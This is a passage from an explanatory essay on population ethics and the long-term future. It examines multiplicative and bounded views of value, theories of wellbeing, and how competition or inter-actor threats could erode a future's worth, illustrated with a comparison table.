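A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining low-scoring futures as barren or hollow. Today's world, with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. Value erosion on this scale could therefore leave billions of people with excellent lives and no reason to feel that anything was missing.

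One reason for such low scores is that the values of different good things may multiply rather than add. For example, happiness and freedom might each be worth little without the other. In a simple model, MacAskill and Moorhouse score a future from 0 to 1 on each of five independent factors and multiply the scores. If every score is equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03, although the average score on each factor is 0.5. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034, while one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

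This model makes selection more worrying, because competition may preserve some good things and remove others. Suppose a future scores 0.9 for knowledge, consciousness, beauty and diversity, but only 0.1 for pleasure. The average score is 0.74, but the model multiplies the scores, which gives less than 0.07. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that limiting each factor to positive scores is a major mistake, since a future could easily be worse than nothing. For instance, a world of suffering workers might be worse than an empty one.

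Whether such a future would be bad also depends on which theory of wellbeing is right. If only pleasant experience matters, a civilisation of machines in constant bliss might be nearly ideal, even if they knew and achieved nothing. Someone who also values friendship and understanding might think it had wasted almost all of its potential. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, a successful locust might have an excellent life. Today these theories often have similar practical implications, because money, health and education help people on all of them. But their implications could be completely different for beings shaped by competition or designed by engineers.

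Another question is whether value grows in proportion to the resources used well. On a linear view it does, so losing half the galaxies means losing half the value. On a bounded view, there is a limit to how good the future can be, and extra resources matter less near that limit. The table applies three such views to possible results of competition. The bounded views assume that a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit, and that an equal amount of suffering is equally bad.

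| Future | Linear | Bounded, with good and bad combined first | Bounded, with good and bad counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives in a fifth of the galaxies, nothing elsewhere | 20% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Good lives around one star, nothing elsewhere | Almost nothing | About 50% | About 50% |
| Good lives in a fifth of the galaxies, suffering around one star | About 20% | Nearly 100% | About 50% |

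The first row matches an earlier example, in which actors with good values grow a tenth more slowly and end up with a fifth of the wealth after millionfold growth. That would be a huge loss on a linear view but might hardly matter on a bounded one. The second row is close to the case Bostrom calls a disaster, in which a worthwhile community survives safely while its rivals take everything else. His judgement is much easier to accept on a linear view.

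MacAskill and Moorhouse think most plausible views set a demanding standard for a mostly great future. Linear views require almost all resources to go to the best possible uses. Views that count good and bad separately require almost no suffering anywhere. Views that subtract the bad from the good and cap the total are the least demanding, but they have a strange consequence. If vast amounts of good and bad cancelled out exactly, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

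Linear views also have strange consequences. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-perfect future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia limited to one star system. People who cannot accept this have some reason to judge a competitive future less harshly, as long as it contains enough good lives and little suffering.

The future could lose most of its possible value even without competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a peaceful and prosperous society might mistreat digital minds, choose the wrong population size or ban the most valuable experiences, and never notice its mistake. On a demanding moral view, most futures that people might choose would therefore also fall far short of what was possible. Competition makes the future worse only to the extent that the alternative would have come closer to the best.

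A world of many rivals may have another danger, because actors can gain by threatening each other. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to torture animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources, and she might carry out the threat if he refuses. If 1% of all resources went to carrying out the worst possible threats and the rest went to the best possible uses, the future would still be worth 98% as much as the best possible one, on a view that weighs good and bad equally. If bad things mattered ten times as much, it would be worth 89% as much, and if they mattered a hundred times as much, it would be worse than extinction.
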